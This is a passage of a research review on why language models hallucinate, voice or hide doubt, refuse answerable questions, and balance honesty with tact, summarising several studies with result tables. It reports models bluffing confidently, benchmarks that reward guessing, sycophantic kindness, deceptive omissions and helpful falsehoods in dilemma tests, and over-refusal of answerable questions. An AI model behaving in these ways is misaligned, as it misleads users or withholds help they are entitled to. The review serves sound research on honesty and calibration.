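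Pretraining would also penalize the model for expressing doubt more often. If it said "I don't know" 40% of the time, to match its 40% chance of being wrong about 1931, its average prediction error would rise by about 0.61 bits per question, almost twenty times the reduction from correcting the overconfidence in the earlier example.

In real text the 2% would vary. People probably admit ignorance more often about obscure bridges than about famous ones, and a model can learn this. It would then admit ignorance somewhat more often when it is unsure, because what is obscure to people is often obscure to the model too. But the correlation is weak, particularly because people who don't know the answer mostly don't reply.

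This is a general problem with imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying demonstrations, without a reward for the result. The person giving the demonstration often knows something that the learner can't observe. A local historian who writes "1931" may have the town records open, but only the year appears in the text. The learner can only average over everything the writer might know. Drawing a reply from that average amounts to guessing what the historian found, then writing as confidently as someone who had found it. The learner can't tell that anything is missing, because a historian with the records open has no reason to express doubt.

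Imitation can also make a model too cautious. A model that does arithmetic better than the people it copies will still use a calculator as often as they did, and it may profess ignorance about things it has learned. More knowledge therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the demonstrations show when the writers were unsure rather than when the model should be.

### Believing its own guess

A guess can also affect the rest of the answer. When a writer in the training text says that a bridge opened in 1932, that is good evidence that it did, and the model learns to predict the following sentences accordingly. When the model itself writes "1932", chosen at random with a probability of 25%, the word is not evidence about the bridge. But the model treats it like the writer's statement, and will go on to explain how the bridge helped the town through the Depression. Pedro Ortega and colleagues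 at DeepMind analysed these errors in 2021, calling them auto-suggestive delusions. They proposed that a model should treat its own outputs as actions, which are not evidence about the world.

In *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*, nostalgebraist argues that post-training makes this worse. The post describes an imaginary document in which a Princeton physicist calls a certain method the state of the art in an invented field. A reader who knows nothing about the field can still predict that the physicist won't say a page later that the method is out of date, since an expert would have checked before writing. Post-training aims to make a model write high-quality answers, which in effect means writing as an ideal expert on whatever the user asks about. Such an expert is never confused and never needs correcting, so a model that imitates one will treat its own inventions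 as if they came from a reliable source.

According to the post, training examples that admit ignorance are also harder to write. To show a model what an expert would say, an annotator needs only the right answer, but such examples teach the model to bluff when it hasn't learned the fact, as well as to give the answer when it has. To show the model when to say "I don't know", the annotator must also find out which facts that particular model has learned. The post suggests letting the model answer first, then training it to be more cautious where its answers were wrong or varied between attempts.

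No experiment supports the argument about the ideal expert, and the post says only that the effect should occur unless post-training counteracts it. One reader replied with a counterexample from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Partway through its reasoning, o1 began a sentence that needed a fact it hadn't yet derived, then stopped and worked the fact out. Models trained to reason can evidently learn to interrupt themselves, at least where a wrong step would lead to a wrong answer.

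### Errors from clean data

Imitation explains why a base model rarely admits ignorance, but it might seem that the model would make few errors if everything it read were true. Kalai and colleagues prove otherwise. They imagine a test made up half of true statements from the training distribution and half of plausible false ones chosen at random. A base model can take this test if we count it as accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. The share of false statements it produces when it writes freely is then at least

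2 × (share of the test it gets wrong) − |V| / |E| − δ.

|V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements that sound plausible. With birthdays the second term is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, measures how far the model's total probability for the statements it accepts differs from their share of the training distribution. It is a weak form of miscalibration, and pretraining pushes it towards zero for the same reason as before, since any gap would leave an easy improvement unused.

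The idea behind the proof is that any probability the model doesn't give to true statements must go to other statements, and nearly all the others that sound plausible are false. If the model can't tell real birthdays from invented ones, it gets about half of the test wrong, and almost every birthday it writes will be false.

For facts with no pattern behind them, the bound is simpler. The hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. This uses an estimator devised by Alan Turing. If 20% of the items in a sample appear only once, the next item has about a 20% chance of being new. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

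Kalai and Vempala had already proved a version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The later paper extends it to prompts and to training text in which people sometimes say "I don't know". Those admissions lower the bound only to the extent that writers make them, as in the bridge example. The bound is also only a minimum. Models have often invented references to books and articles, although real references tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to neural networks storing such details less well than databases do.

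None of this makes hallucination inevitable in an assistant. A program that answered only from a table of known answers and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. But it would predict human writing very badly, because people write about many things that aren't in its table. An assistant that reliably admits ignorance must therefore depart from the text that pretraining taught it to match. Post-training could in principle produce that departure, but in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper, Vempala complains that post-training instead penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

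### Grades that reward guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, a model gets its best expected score by always guessing, however small its chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks graded answers as simply right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies on a ten-point scale, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that includes some made-up information.

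Developers choose training methods and data partly by these scores, so methods that make a model guess look better than methods that make it admit doubt. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and describes other pressures toward guessing, including human raters' preference for confident answers.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is an old one from school exams, which is to deduct points for errors. They would choose a confidence threshold t and tell the model that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect a score of

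p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The best policy is to answer when confidence exceeds the threshold and to abstain when it doesn't. For the bridge, where the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right, the results are:

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score for "1931" | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1931 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 1931 |
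| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

AI researchers have penalized errors before, too. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, and that the main benchmarks should adopt this practice, since a separate hallucination test has little influence when many others reward guessing. Stating the penalty matters because how confident a model should be before answering depends on the situation. A wrong guess about a drug dose does more harm than a wrong guess about what an acronym stands for.

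*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, also reports an experiment with four leading models of late 2025. The researchers asked each model 4,326 short factual questions from a benchmark called SimpleQA. They then tried a simple check in which the model answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. The table gives percentages, calculated from the published scores, first without the check and then with it.

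| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

Two answers were enough to remove a third of Opus 4.5's errors and about two-thirds of the other models'. The doubt was there to use, but every model lost accuracy by using it, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. When the question stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the researchers changed the check so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.)

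The models also abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, though not nearly enough. Without the check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a reply to the original paper, points out that the paper's central idea isn't new. Kalai and colleagues say that others had already recognised the problem with right-or-wrong grading. A more serious weakness is that neither version of the paper trains a model under different grading to see whether it guesses less. The *Nature* experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage one remedy, but not that they caused the guessing. Stated penalties are also rare outside exams. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people seldom tell a chatbot how confident it should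 be before it answers, so an assistant has to judge for itself how serious an error would be.

Before anyone mentioned a penalty, Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro about 1%, although their developers compete on many of the same benchmarks. Developers evidently have some freedom to train a model that admits ignorance, but doing so lowers their rankings. When Opus 4.5 answered, it was right about 55% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5 or Grok 4. It came last of the four models on plain accuracy, but would have come second if each error had lost it a point.

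## Do models voice doubt when they have it?

A model that is in doubt can honestly decline to answer, or it can give its best guess with a warning. For example, a model that is 60% sure a bridge opened in 1931 can say "I think it was 1931, but I'm not certain", which gives the user the most likely date and a reason to check it. The warning helps only if the model includes it when in doubt and leaves it out otherwise, and counting hedges can't show whether it does this.

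### How often models hedged in 2023

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested nine models available in 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. They put 284 multiple-choice questions to each model with 49 different prompts. When the prompt only asked the question, 5% of answers expressed confidence or doubt. When the prompt also asked the model to express its confidence or doubt, about 65% did, and most of the models expressed certainty more often than doubt.

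When the prompt called for wording that signals confidence or doubt, 47% of the answers with a strengthener, such as "I'm certain", were wrong. That is a high error rate for such phrases, but 68% of the hedged answers were wrong, so the wording did carry some information.

People also take an answer as confident when it has no phrase expressing certainty or doubt. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, each with the opening words of an imaginary AI's reply. People chose to rely on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and almost as often when it was a plain one such as "The answer is". When the opening expressed doubt, about 90% preferred to look the answer up.

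In a longer version with different participants, Marvin gave five confidently worded wrong answers among the first 20 questions, then used its phrases correctly. In the later rounds, these participants made the right choice 86% of the time, compared with 98% for a group that had seen Marvin hedge five right answers instead. The confident errors did lasting damage to people's ability to interpret Marvin's wording, but the needless hedging didn't.

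Zhou and colleagues compared models at different stages of training to find out where the overconfidence came from. The base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more hedges than strengtheners, and so did a version of GPT-3 trained further on example answers. The versions trained on human ratings used more strengtheners than hedges.

Developers often train on ratings through a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices between replies and then scores new ones. Zhou and colleagues had an open reward model score different styles of reply to questions about capital cities. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies with strengtheners 0.82 and replies with hedges −1.86. The human ratings used to train this model were much less one-sided. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the replies that raters preferred and 5.02% of those they rejected. Raters slightly disfavoured strengtheners too,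 so they seem to have mildly disliked hedging rather than liked certainty.

This is fairly good evidence that training on ratings made models sound surer. It doesn't show that base models were more honest, because the comparison between stages counts phrases without checking which answers they appeared in. A model that hedges half its answers at random is less informative to the user than one that hedges only the few it is unsure about. People on Stack Exchange often write "I think" to be polite, which is a reason to suspect that base models hedge whether or not they are unsure.

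### Comparing the words with the doubt

Faithful uncertainty is agreement between the doubt a model puts into words and the doubt shown by how much its answers vary when someone asks again. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, set out how to measure it:

1. Ask the question many more times. The model's confidence in a claim is the share of these further answers that don't contradict it.
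2. Have a second language model estimate, from the wording alone, how probable a reader would think the claim is. This is the claim's decisiveness.
3. Subtract the gap between the two from 1:

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|,

averaged over all the claims in the reply.

If 30 of 50 further answers about the bridge agree on 1931, the model's confidence is 0.6. "The bridge opened in 1931" has a decisiveness of about 1, so its faithfulness is 0.6. "It was probably 1931" might have a decisiveness of 0.7, which would raise the faithfulness to 0.9.

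The calculation doesn't use the true date. If the model answers 1931 every time, an unhedged "1931" is perfectly faithful even if the bridge opened in 1913. Yona and colleagues call this an honest mistake, which corresponds to the earlier distinction between honesty and truthfulness. Faithful uncertainty is also easier to achieve than accuracy, at least in principle, because it depends only on information inside the model.

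A model's overall score averages faithfulness evenly over all confidence levels from 0 to 1, so a model can't score well just because most questions were easy. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. Yona and colleagues take a score of 0.5 to mean that a model's wording is unrelated to its confidence, and in May 2026 they gave leading models scores of 0.5 to 0.7.

Even that may overstate how well the models voice their doubt. A model that called every answer a toss-up would score 0.75 by the same formula, because its wording would never be more than 0.5 away from its confidence. Yet its wording would be as uninformative as constant certainty. A score of 0.6 or 0.7 can therefore mean that a model partly matches its words to its doubt, or only that it sounds less sure of everything.

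### Asking models to hedge

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), the widest survey of these scores, tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. Without any instruction about uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. Many answers contained no hedge, and models often sounded almost completely certain even when their answers varied a great deal. A simple request to express uncertainty raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62, using the best of several wordings for each set of questions.

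Liu and colleagues then wrote longer prompts that told a model it was good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave it examples of hedged language. These prompts raised some models' averages by up to 0.30 compared with giving no instruction. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple request in 83% of comparisons.

It is less clear that the models' wording reflected their actual doubt. On one set of questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.57 with the simple request and 0.75 with the full prompt. A prompt that kept the examples of hedging but dropped the text about self-awareness scored 0.68 or 0.69, so most of the gain came from encouraging the model to hedge. The model would also have scored 0.75 by wording every answer as a toss-up.

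Models may use hedges consistently but mean something different by them than people do. A model might say "perhaps" whenever it is 90% sure and "I believe" whenever it is 60% sure. People would misread these phrases at first but could learn what the model means by them. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for this kind of consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told the models to use a hedge when uncertain, then calculated the average confidence behind each phrase.

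The models' average confidence was nearly the same whichever phrase they used. Within a set of questions, the averages for different phrases typically varied by only 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Confidence in individual answers generally ranged from 0 to 1, so the phrases could have reflected much larger differences.

The confidence a phrase expressed also depended on the subject. A reader who had learned how GPT-5's phrases matched its confidence from its answers to one set of questions would misjudge that confidence by 0.11 on average for new questions from the same set, but by 0.26 for questions from other sets.

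The models did better at keeping phrases in the same order of confidence from one set to another. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between sets was 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order, but it fell to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out "no hedge", which they had counted as a phrase. Most other models showed a similar drop. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but very little from which hedge it chooses.

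Liu and Cohan also tried a MetaFaith prompt on four models. In all four, the differences in confidence between phrases shrank. This fits the suspicion that the prompt makes models sound less sure in general without making their choice of words more informative.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. It compares how sure an answer sounds with whether the answer is right. The measure is roughly the chance that a right answer sounds surer than a wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the score for GPT-5-mini's wording, along with the score for a measure based on how the meaning of its answers varied when it was asked again.

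| Questions | Wording, no instruction | Wording, told to hedge when unsure | Variation between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 76 | 81 | 73 |
| NQ-Open | 54 | 60 | 71 |
| PopQA | 57 | 67 | 81 |

The instruction helped on all three sets, so the model has some ability to hedge in the right places but doesn't use it by default. On NQ-Open and PopQA, though, the wording conveyed much less than the variation did. Results on SimpleQA may look better because its questions are hard enough to draw more "I don't know" replies, which Tao and colleagues counted as zero confidence. They also trained a small Qwen model on hedged answers, which improved its wording on several question sets.

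### Hesitation without doubt

Models trained to reason at length fill their working with phrases such as "wait" and "let me check that again". Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, examined whether such hesitation reflects doubt. They compared two ordinary assistants with versions of the same models that other researchers had trained to imitate long worked solutions in mathematics and science. Those solutions came from another model, DeepSeek-R1, which writes in this hesitant style.

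On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of the Llama model's reasoning fell from 0.80 to 0.46. Its internal confidence, which Gani and colleagues estimated from its activations and word probabilities, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89. The Qwen model changed in the same way, and the faithfulness of both models fell sharply. This is one of the clearest cases in the research of models learning to sound hesitant without becoming less sure.

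However, "wait" in the middle of a calculation may prompt the model to check its work rather than express doubt, as a person might mutter it while still expecting the sum to come out right. The measurement is also uncertain because it depends on how confidence is estimated. Across the study, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with an estimate based on word probabilities but only 0.10 with one based on repeated attempts, and the comparison of the two assistants didn't use repeated attempts.

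In a wider group of reasoning models, Gani and colleagues found scores of about 0.64 to 0.78. These aren't comparable to the 0.5 to 0.7 for leading models, because they come from a variant of the score that covers only the range of confidence each model shows. Prompts like those that raised scores in MetaFaith made almost no difference here.

### Questions a model can't answer

An outright "I don't know" is easier to recognise than a well-placed hedge. In *BEHONEST*, Chern, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, on 7,648 questions that no model could answer, such as whether we will ever discover alien life. They didn't tell the models that they could decline to answer, and the models rarely did so when unsure, although they could generally express what they did know.

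Even a good result on questions nobody can answer would show little self-knowledge, because people often write that the answers are unknown. A model can learn from text that "nobody knows" follows a question about alien life, much as it learns that "Paris" follows a question about France's capital. A harder test is to ask about a fact that many people know but the model has not learned.

Tests of obscure facts, such as SimpleQA, come closer to answering this question. Yona and colleagues describe a split among leading models on SimpleQA Verified, a similar test. Most declined few questions and made many errors. The models that avoided errors did so by declining many questions, including some they would have answered correctly. Yona and colleagues also cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test of unanswerable questions, as evidence that extended reasoning makes models worse at abstaining.

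Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, checked what the model had a chance to learn, which none of the tests above does. They used Pythia, an open base model from 2023 whose training text is public. For each of about 51,000 trivia questions, they searched that text for documents containing the answer and had a language model judge whether any of them was enough to answer the question. If none was, the right reply was "I don't know". The test set has 10,672 questions that Pythia could have learned to answer and 594 that it could not.

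Kusuma and colleagues told Pythia to say "I don't know" when it didn't know an answer, and it scored about 31 out of 100 on a measure that combines accuracy with appropriate refusal. They then used several methods to train it to admit ignorance. One used example answers, another added preference training, and a third, R-Tuning, taught the model to follow each answer with "I am sure" or "I am unsure". The scores rose to about 40.

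That looks like a modest gain in honesty, but the published precision and recall suggest otherwise. Together they imply how many of the 11,266 questions each version declined:

| Method | Right answers, % of answerable questions | Questions declined (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 31 | 220 |
| Example answers | 40 | 310 |
| Preference training | 41 | under 20 |
| R-Tuning | 41 | under 20 |
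| RETAIN (searches the training text) | 55 | 1,950 |

Nearly all the improvement from training came from answering more questions correctly. After training with two of the methods meant to teach it to admit ignorance, Pythia almost never did so, probably because "I don't know" was the right reply to fewer than 5% of the training questions. If a model can't tell which questions those are, its best prediction is always to give an answer. Kusuma and colleagues found that Pythia's word probabilities looked nearly the same for both types of question, so it had little basis for telling them apart, at least by that measure.

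Kusuma and colleagues also define knowledge generously. If the answer appeared in even one suitable document, the benchmark counts "I don't know" as a mistake, though Pythia may have retained nothing from that document. A person who read a date and forgot it would be honest to say they don't know it. An earlier method classed a question as unanswerable for a model unless the model got it right every time. Kusuma and colleagues object that this detects inconsistency rather than missing knowledge, and they found that 94.7% of the questions it would class as unanswerable did have an answer in the training text. But the earlier method may be a better test of whether a model is honest about what it can reliably recall.

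### The price of "I don't know"

RETAIN, the method Kusuma and colleagues propose, searches the training text for each question and declines to answer if a trained classifier finds no document with the answer. It therefore doesn't depend on the model's sense of its own knowledge. It scored 59, far above the others. But it declined about 1,950 questions when only 594 were unanswerable, so it must have declined at least 1,350 that had an answer in the text, which researchers call over-refusal.

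Over-refusal is hard to avoid even for a well-calibrated model. A model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. It can answer everything and be wrong 40% of the time, or decline everything and withhold all the right answers. To decline selectively, it needs what Yona and colleagues call discrimination, meaning higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones.

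Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. It gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 71% of the time, which is within the range reported for real models. To cut its errors to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With a rate of 85%, the top of the usual range, it still had to withhold about 28%. The loss became negligible only at 95% or more, which no existing method reaches on questions that depend on knowledge. These figures come from simulated data, but they help explain why developers are reluctant to train models to abstain.

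Training examples that end in "I don't know" have to match what the particular model knows, which changes during training. Yona and colleagues warn that a model may learn only a rule of thumb from them, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare. It would then appear to hedge appropriately on most tests, even though its hedging didn't depend on how uncertain it was.

They argue that models should hedge more and decline less. If a model is 60% confident and says "probably 1931", the user gets an answer that may be right and a warning that it may be wrong. That is sensible for questions about bridges, but less so on the parents' forum, where the woman half remembered a dose and kept it to herself. "I think it's one spoonful" would have expressed her doubt faithfully, but a tired father might have acted on it. A model could score 1 for faithful uncertainty and still lack the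 restraint that people on the forum expect.

### A lost norm or a missing one

Assistants may seldom voice doubt because post-training removes a norm that the base model had learned from text, or because the base model never learned more than the wording. The shift from hedges to strengtheners in the 2023 models and the damage that post-training often does to calibration both support the first explanation. The most direct evidence is in Liu and colleagues' survey, which includes base models and models derived from them. The last column of the table gives the correlation between how decisive a model's answers sounded and how confident it was, comparing averages across sets of questions and prompts.

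| Model | Faithfulness, no instruction | Faithfulness, best instruction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 0.52 | 0.60 | −0.09 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after example answers | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 0.40 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Tulu 3 8B, finished | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
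| Qwen2.5 7B, post-trained | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

The base version of Llama sounded less sure when its answers varied more, but Meta's post-training removed this relationship. Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built from the same base model, kept part of it after training on example answers and lost it after preference training. Two other results weaken the case that post-training removes a norm the base model had learned. The Qwen base model showed almost no such relationship, and the Llama and Qwen base models were both less faithful overall than their post-trained versions.

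The correlation also compares averages, so it can't show that Llama's base version hedged on the specific answers it doubted. A model that only copied how much people hedge on each subject would show some correlation too, because subjects that are hard for people are often hard for models.

Some direct evidence also suggests that base models rarely voice their doubt. Pythia declined to answer only about 2% of questions even when the prompt told it to admit ignorance, and GPT-2 voiced doubt about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar topics. Both results are limited evidence, because the models are weak by current standards and base models often ignore instructions. Yona and colleagues likewise say that base models rarely express doubt unprompted, because they learned from authoritative-sounding text, but they also say that post-training degrades the base model's sense of its own uncertainty.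 These two claims are compatible, because a model may have an accurate sense of its uncertainty without tending to report it.

The second explanation therefore fits better, with one amendment. Base models seem to learn the wording of doubt and, in at least one case, a loose link between that wording and subjects they are unsure about. Post-training can remove that link, but there is no good evidence that it destroys a settled disposition to admit doubt. Assistants can still express doubt after post-training, since GPT-5-mini's hedges became more informative when someone asked for them. A firmer answer would require comparing the base and post-trained versions of the same model on the same questions, and checking, answer by answer, whether the model hedges where its repeated attempts disagree.

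## Do models learn when to soften, leave out or keep a confidence?

Restraint is harder to learn from text than candour or admitting ignorance, because a hedge or an "I don't know" appears on the page, while a kept secret, like the father's divorce on the parents' forum, usually leaves no trace. People do complain when a friend passes on a secret, but they seldom comment on everyday omissions.

Restraint can also conflict with candour. The father hadn't mentioned the cold remedy or his divorce on the thread, yet the woman warned about the remedy and left out the divorce. A model that had learned only to volunteer less would have left out the warning as well.

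### Kind words about a bad cake

When a friend asks how their cake tasted and it was awful, honesty conflicts with kindness. The psychologist Erica Yoon and colleagues studied how people handle this by having them choose among eight descriptions, four adjectives and their negations. People who wanted to be both informative and kind tended to describe bad work indirectly, for example by calling a terrible cake "not amazing". That description is true, and the listener can usually infer that the cake was bad.

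Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, gave the same situations to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They assumed that a speaker chooses words by a weighted sum:

utility = w₁ × informativeness + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × presentation.

Informativeness is how well the listener can recover the speaker's real opinion, and kindness is how good an opinion the listener will infer. Presentation is how clearly the words show the balance the speaker wants to appear to strike between the two. That balance runs from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information). For people, it was 0.49 when they were trying to be informative and 0.36 when they were trying to be both informative and kind.

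Without any instruction, the models favoured being informative over being kind, and reasoning first shifted the balance about 0.2 further towards informativeness. Instructions to be kind or informative affected the models much more than they affected people. When told to make someone feel good, the models put a lot of weight on seeming kind but little on being informative or actually being kind. Murthy and colleagues suggest that this pattern is typical of sycophancy.

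Choosing from eight phrases is easier than writing a tactful, truthful reply from scratch. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) studies open-ended replies and reports that models rely too much on hedging and indirectness, even where people prefer warmth. Some of these hedges may express politeness rather than doubt, as on Stack Exchange.

White lies go further than softening. *TactfulToM* (2025) breaks a white lie into the lie, the truth and the real reason for telling it. GPT-4o struggled to detect white lies in early tests, so when the researchers used it to write test conversations, they gave it only one of these elements at a time. The reason matters most for judging tact, because the same words can spare a person's feelings or cheat that person. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) looks for directions inside a model that separate white lies from malicious ones,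 and false statements from misleading omissions. Its tests use prompts that call for lies, so they can't show whether a model has learned when an omission is acceptable.

Training a model to sound warmer can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

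Some developers don't want their models to follow the human norm on white lies. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, mostly favours judgement over fixed rules. But it treats honesty as almost a fixed rule, and forbids even the white lie of claiming to love a gift. The blogger thezvi approves of this strictness in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Given this rule, a refusal by Claude to praise a bad gift would be poor evidence of what it learned from human writing, where people often praise bad gifts.

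### Helpful falsehoods and misleading truths

People often round the time to the nearest five minutes when asked, but give the exact time to someone setting a watch. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) use this example in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* to show that how precise to be depends on what the listener needs. They tested models with a game from psychology in which a tour guide helps a tourist pick one of three mushrooms. Each colour and pattern adds to or subtracts from a mushroom's taste, and only the guide knows the values.

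The guide may state the value of one feature. "Spots are worth +1" can be true and still lead the tourist to a spotted blue mushroom that tastes bad overall. "Red is worth +1" can be false and still steer the tourist away from the blue one. Liu and colleagues score a statement as

λ × helpfulness + (1 − λ) × honesty.

A true statement scores +1 for honesty and a false one scores −1. A statement's helpfulness is the expected taste of the mushroom the tourist picks after hearing it. The weight λ, estimated from the model's choices, is 0 if only honesty affects those choices and 1 if only helpfulness does.

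In the first experiment, the models could choose any feature and any of five values, so random statements would be true 20% of the time. The table gives percentages, first for immediate answers and then for answers after step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | True | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base | 41 → 56 | 51 → 87 |
| Llama 2 70B, post-trained | 59 → 57 | 74 → 94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, base | 63 → 55 | 61 → 60 |
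| Mixtral 8x7B, post-trained | 91 → 57 | 72 → 83 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98 → 96 | 66 → 73 |
| GPT-4 | 100 → 100 | 90 → 91 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100 → 100 | 89 → 90 |

When answering immediately, the post-trained versions of Llama and Mixtral were more truthful and more helpful than the base versions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to training on human preferences. Some of the gain may come from greater competence, because a base model that misreads the list of values will give false answers by mistake.

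Reasoning shifted models towards helpfulness, with very strong evidence of a higher λ in four of the seven. The loss of honesty was less consistent. It was large only for the post-trained Mixtral, and the base Llama became more truthful. But when the post-trained Mixtral said something false after reasoning, the statement was helpful 81% of the time, up from 48%, so reasoning seems to have steered its falsehoods towards ones that helped the tourist.

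The second experiment is closer to a test of restraint, because the model sees a ready-made statement and decides whether to say it or stay silent. The table shows how often each model spoke when it answered immediately, and what share of the statements it made were true or helpful.

| Model | Spoke, % | True, % | Helpful, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base | 100 | 31 | 59 |
| Llama 2 70B, post-trained | 0 | – | – |
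| Mixtral 8x7B, base | 75 | 30 | 60 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, post-trained | 43 | 76 | 61 |
| GPT-4 | 28 | 99 | 63 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 31 | 85 | 64 |

The raw figures suggest that the base Mixtral was hardly selecting for truth or helpfulness, although Liu and colleagues conclude from its estimated λ of 1 that it strongly preferred helpfulness. The base Llama said everything, so its 31% and 59% roughly describe the statements on offer. Mixtral turned down a quarter of them and still ended up with almost the same mix. After post-training, Llama went from always speaking to always staying silent, which isn't restraint either.

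GPT-4 Turbo showed the most restraint when it reasoned first. It spoke only 19% of the time, and of what it said, 94% was true and 79% was helpful. It mostly withheld true statements that would have misled the tourist. It also avoided falsehoods more strictly than people do, since people tend to accept a false statement if it is helpful enough.

Newer models seem to become more honest when they reason. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave post-trained models dilemmas such as whether to correct a manager who praises you for a teammate's analysis. Accepting the praise in silence is a dishonest omission, but speaking up means losing a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered at once, and more often when they reasoned first. Longer reasoning generally increased the rate further.

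The two results may be compatible. A false statement about a mushroom helps the listener, whereas staying silent about unearned praise helps the person who stays silent, so thinking about who gains could push a model in opposite directions in the two cases. The models are also two years apart.

The reasoning itself explains little. When Yuan and colleagues showed another model the reasoning without the final decision, it correctly predicted 97% of the honest decisions but only 53% of the deceptive ones, about the same as guessing. Deceptive choices were also more likely than honest ones to flip when the researchers reworded the dilemma or added noise to the model's activations. They infer that deception occupies smaller, less stable regions inside the model, and that reasoning gives the model a chance to drift out of them. Some of this asymmetry might appear in any model that chooses honesty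 80% of the time, because its deceptive answers are more likely to be borderline.

### Keeping a confidence

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is the standard account of what makes a disclosure wrong. As *Capable but Careless* (2026) summarizes it, information shared in one setting comes with norms about who may receive it, in what form and for what purpose. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may expect to reach a doctor but not a bank's loan officer.

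The woman on the forum could mention the divorce when replying to the father's private message, but posting the same sentence on the public thread would betray him. Nothing in the wording shows that it's a leak, so a model has to keep track of where the information came from and who will see it.

*Privacy Conductor* (2026) reviews the history of privacy tests for models. ConfAIde found that models often reveal information they should withhold in the context. PrivacyLens then moved from testing models' judgements to testing their actions, such as sending an email on a user's behalf, and PrivaCI-Bench drew its cases from court decisions. In PrivacyLens, a model passes if it withholds or redacts the sensitive detail, but a model that withheld everything would also pass. Newer tests, such as the one in *Capable but Careless*, therefore require an agent to share some facts and withhold others.

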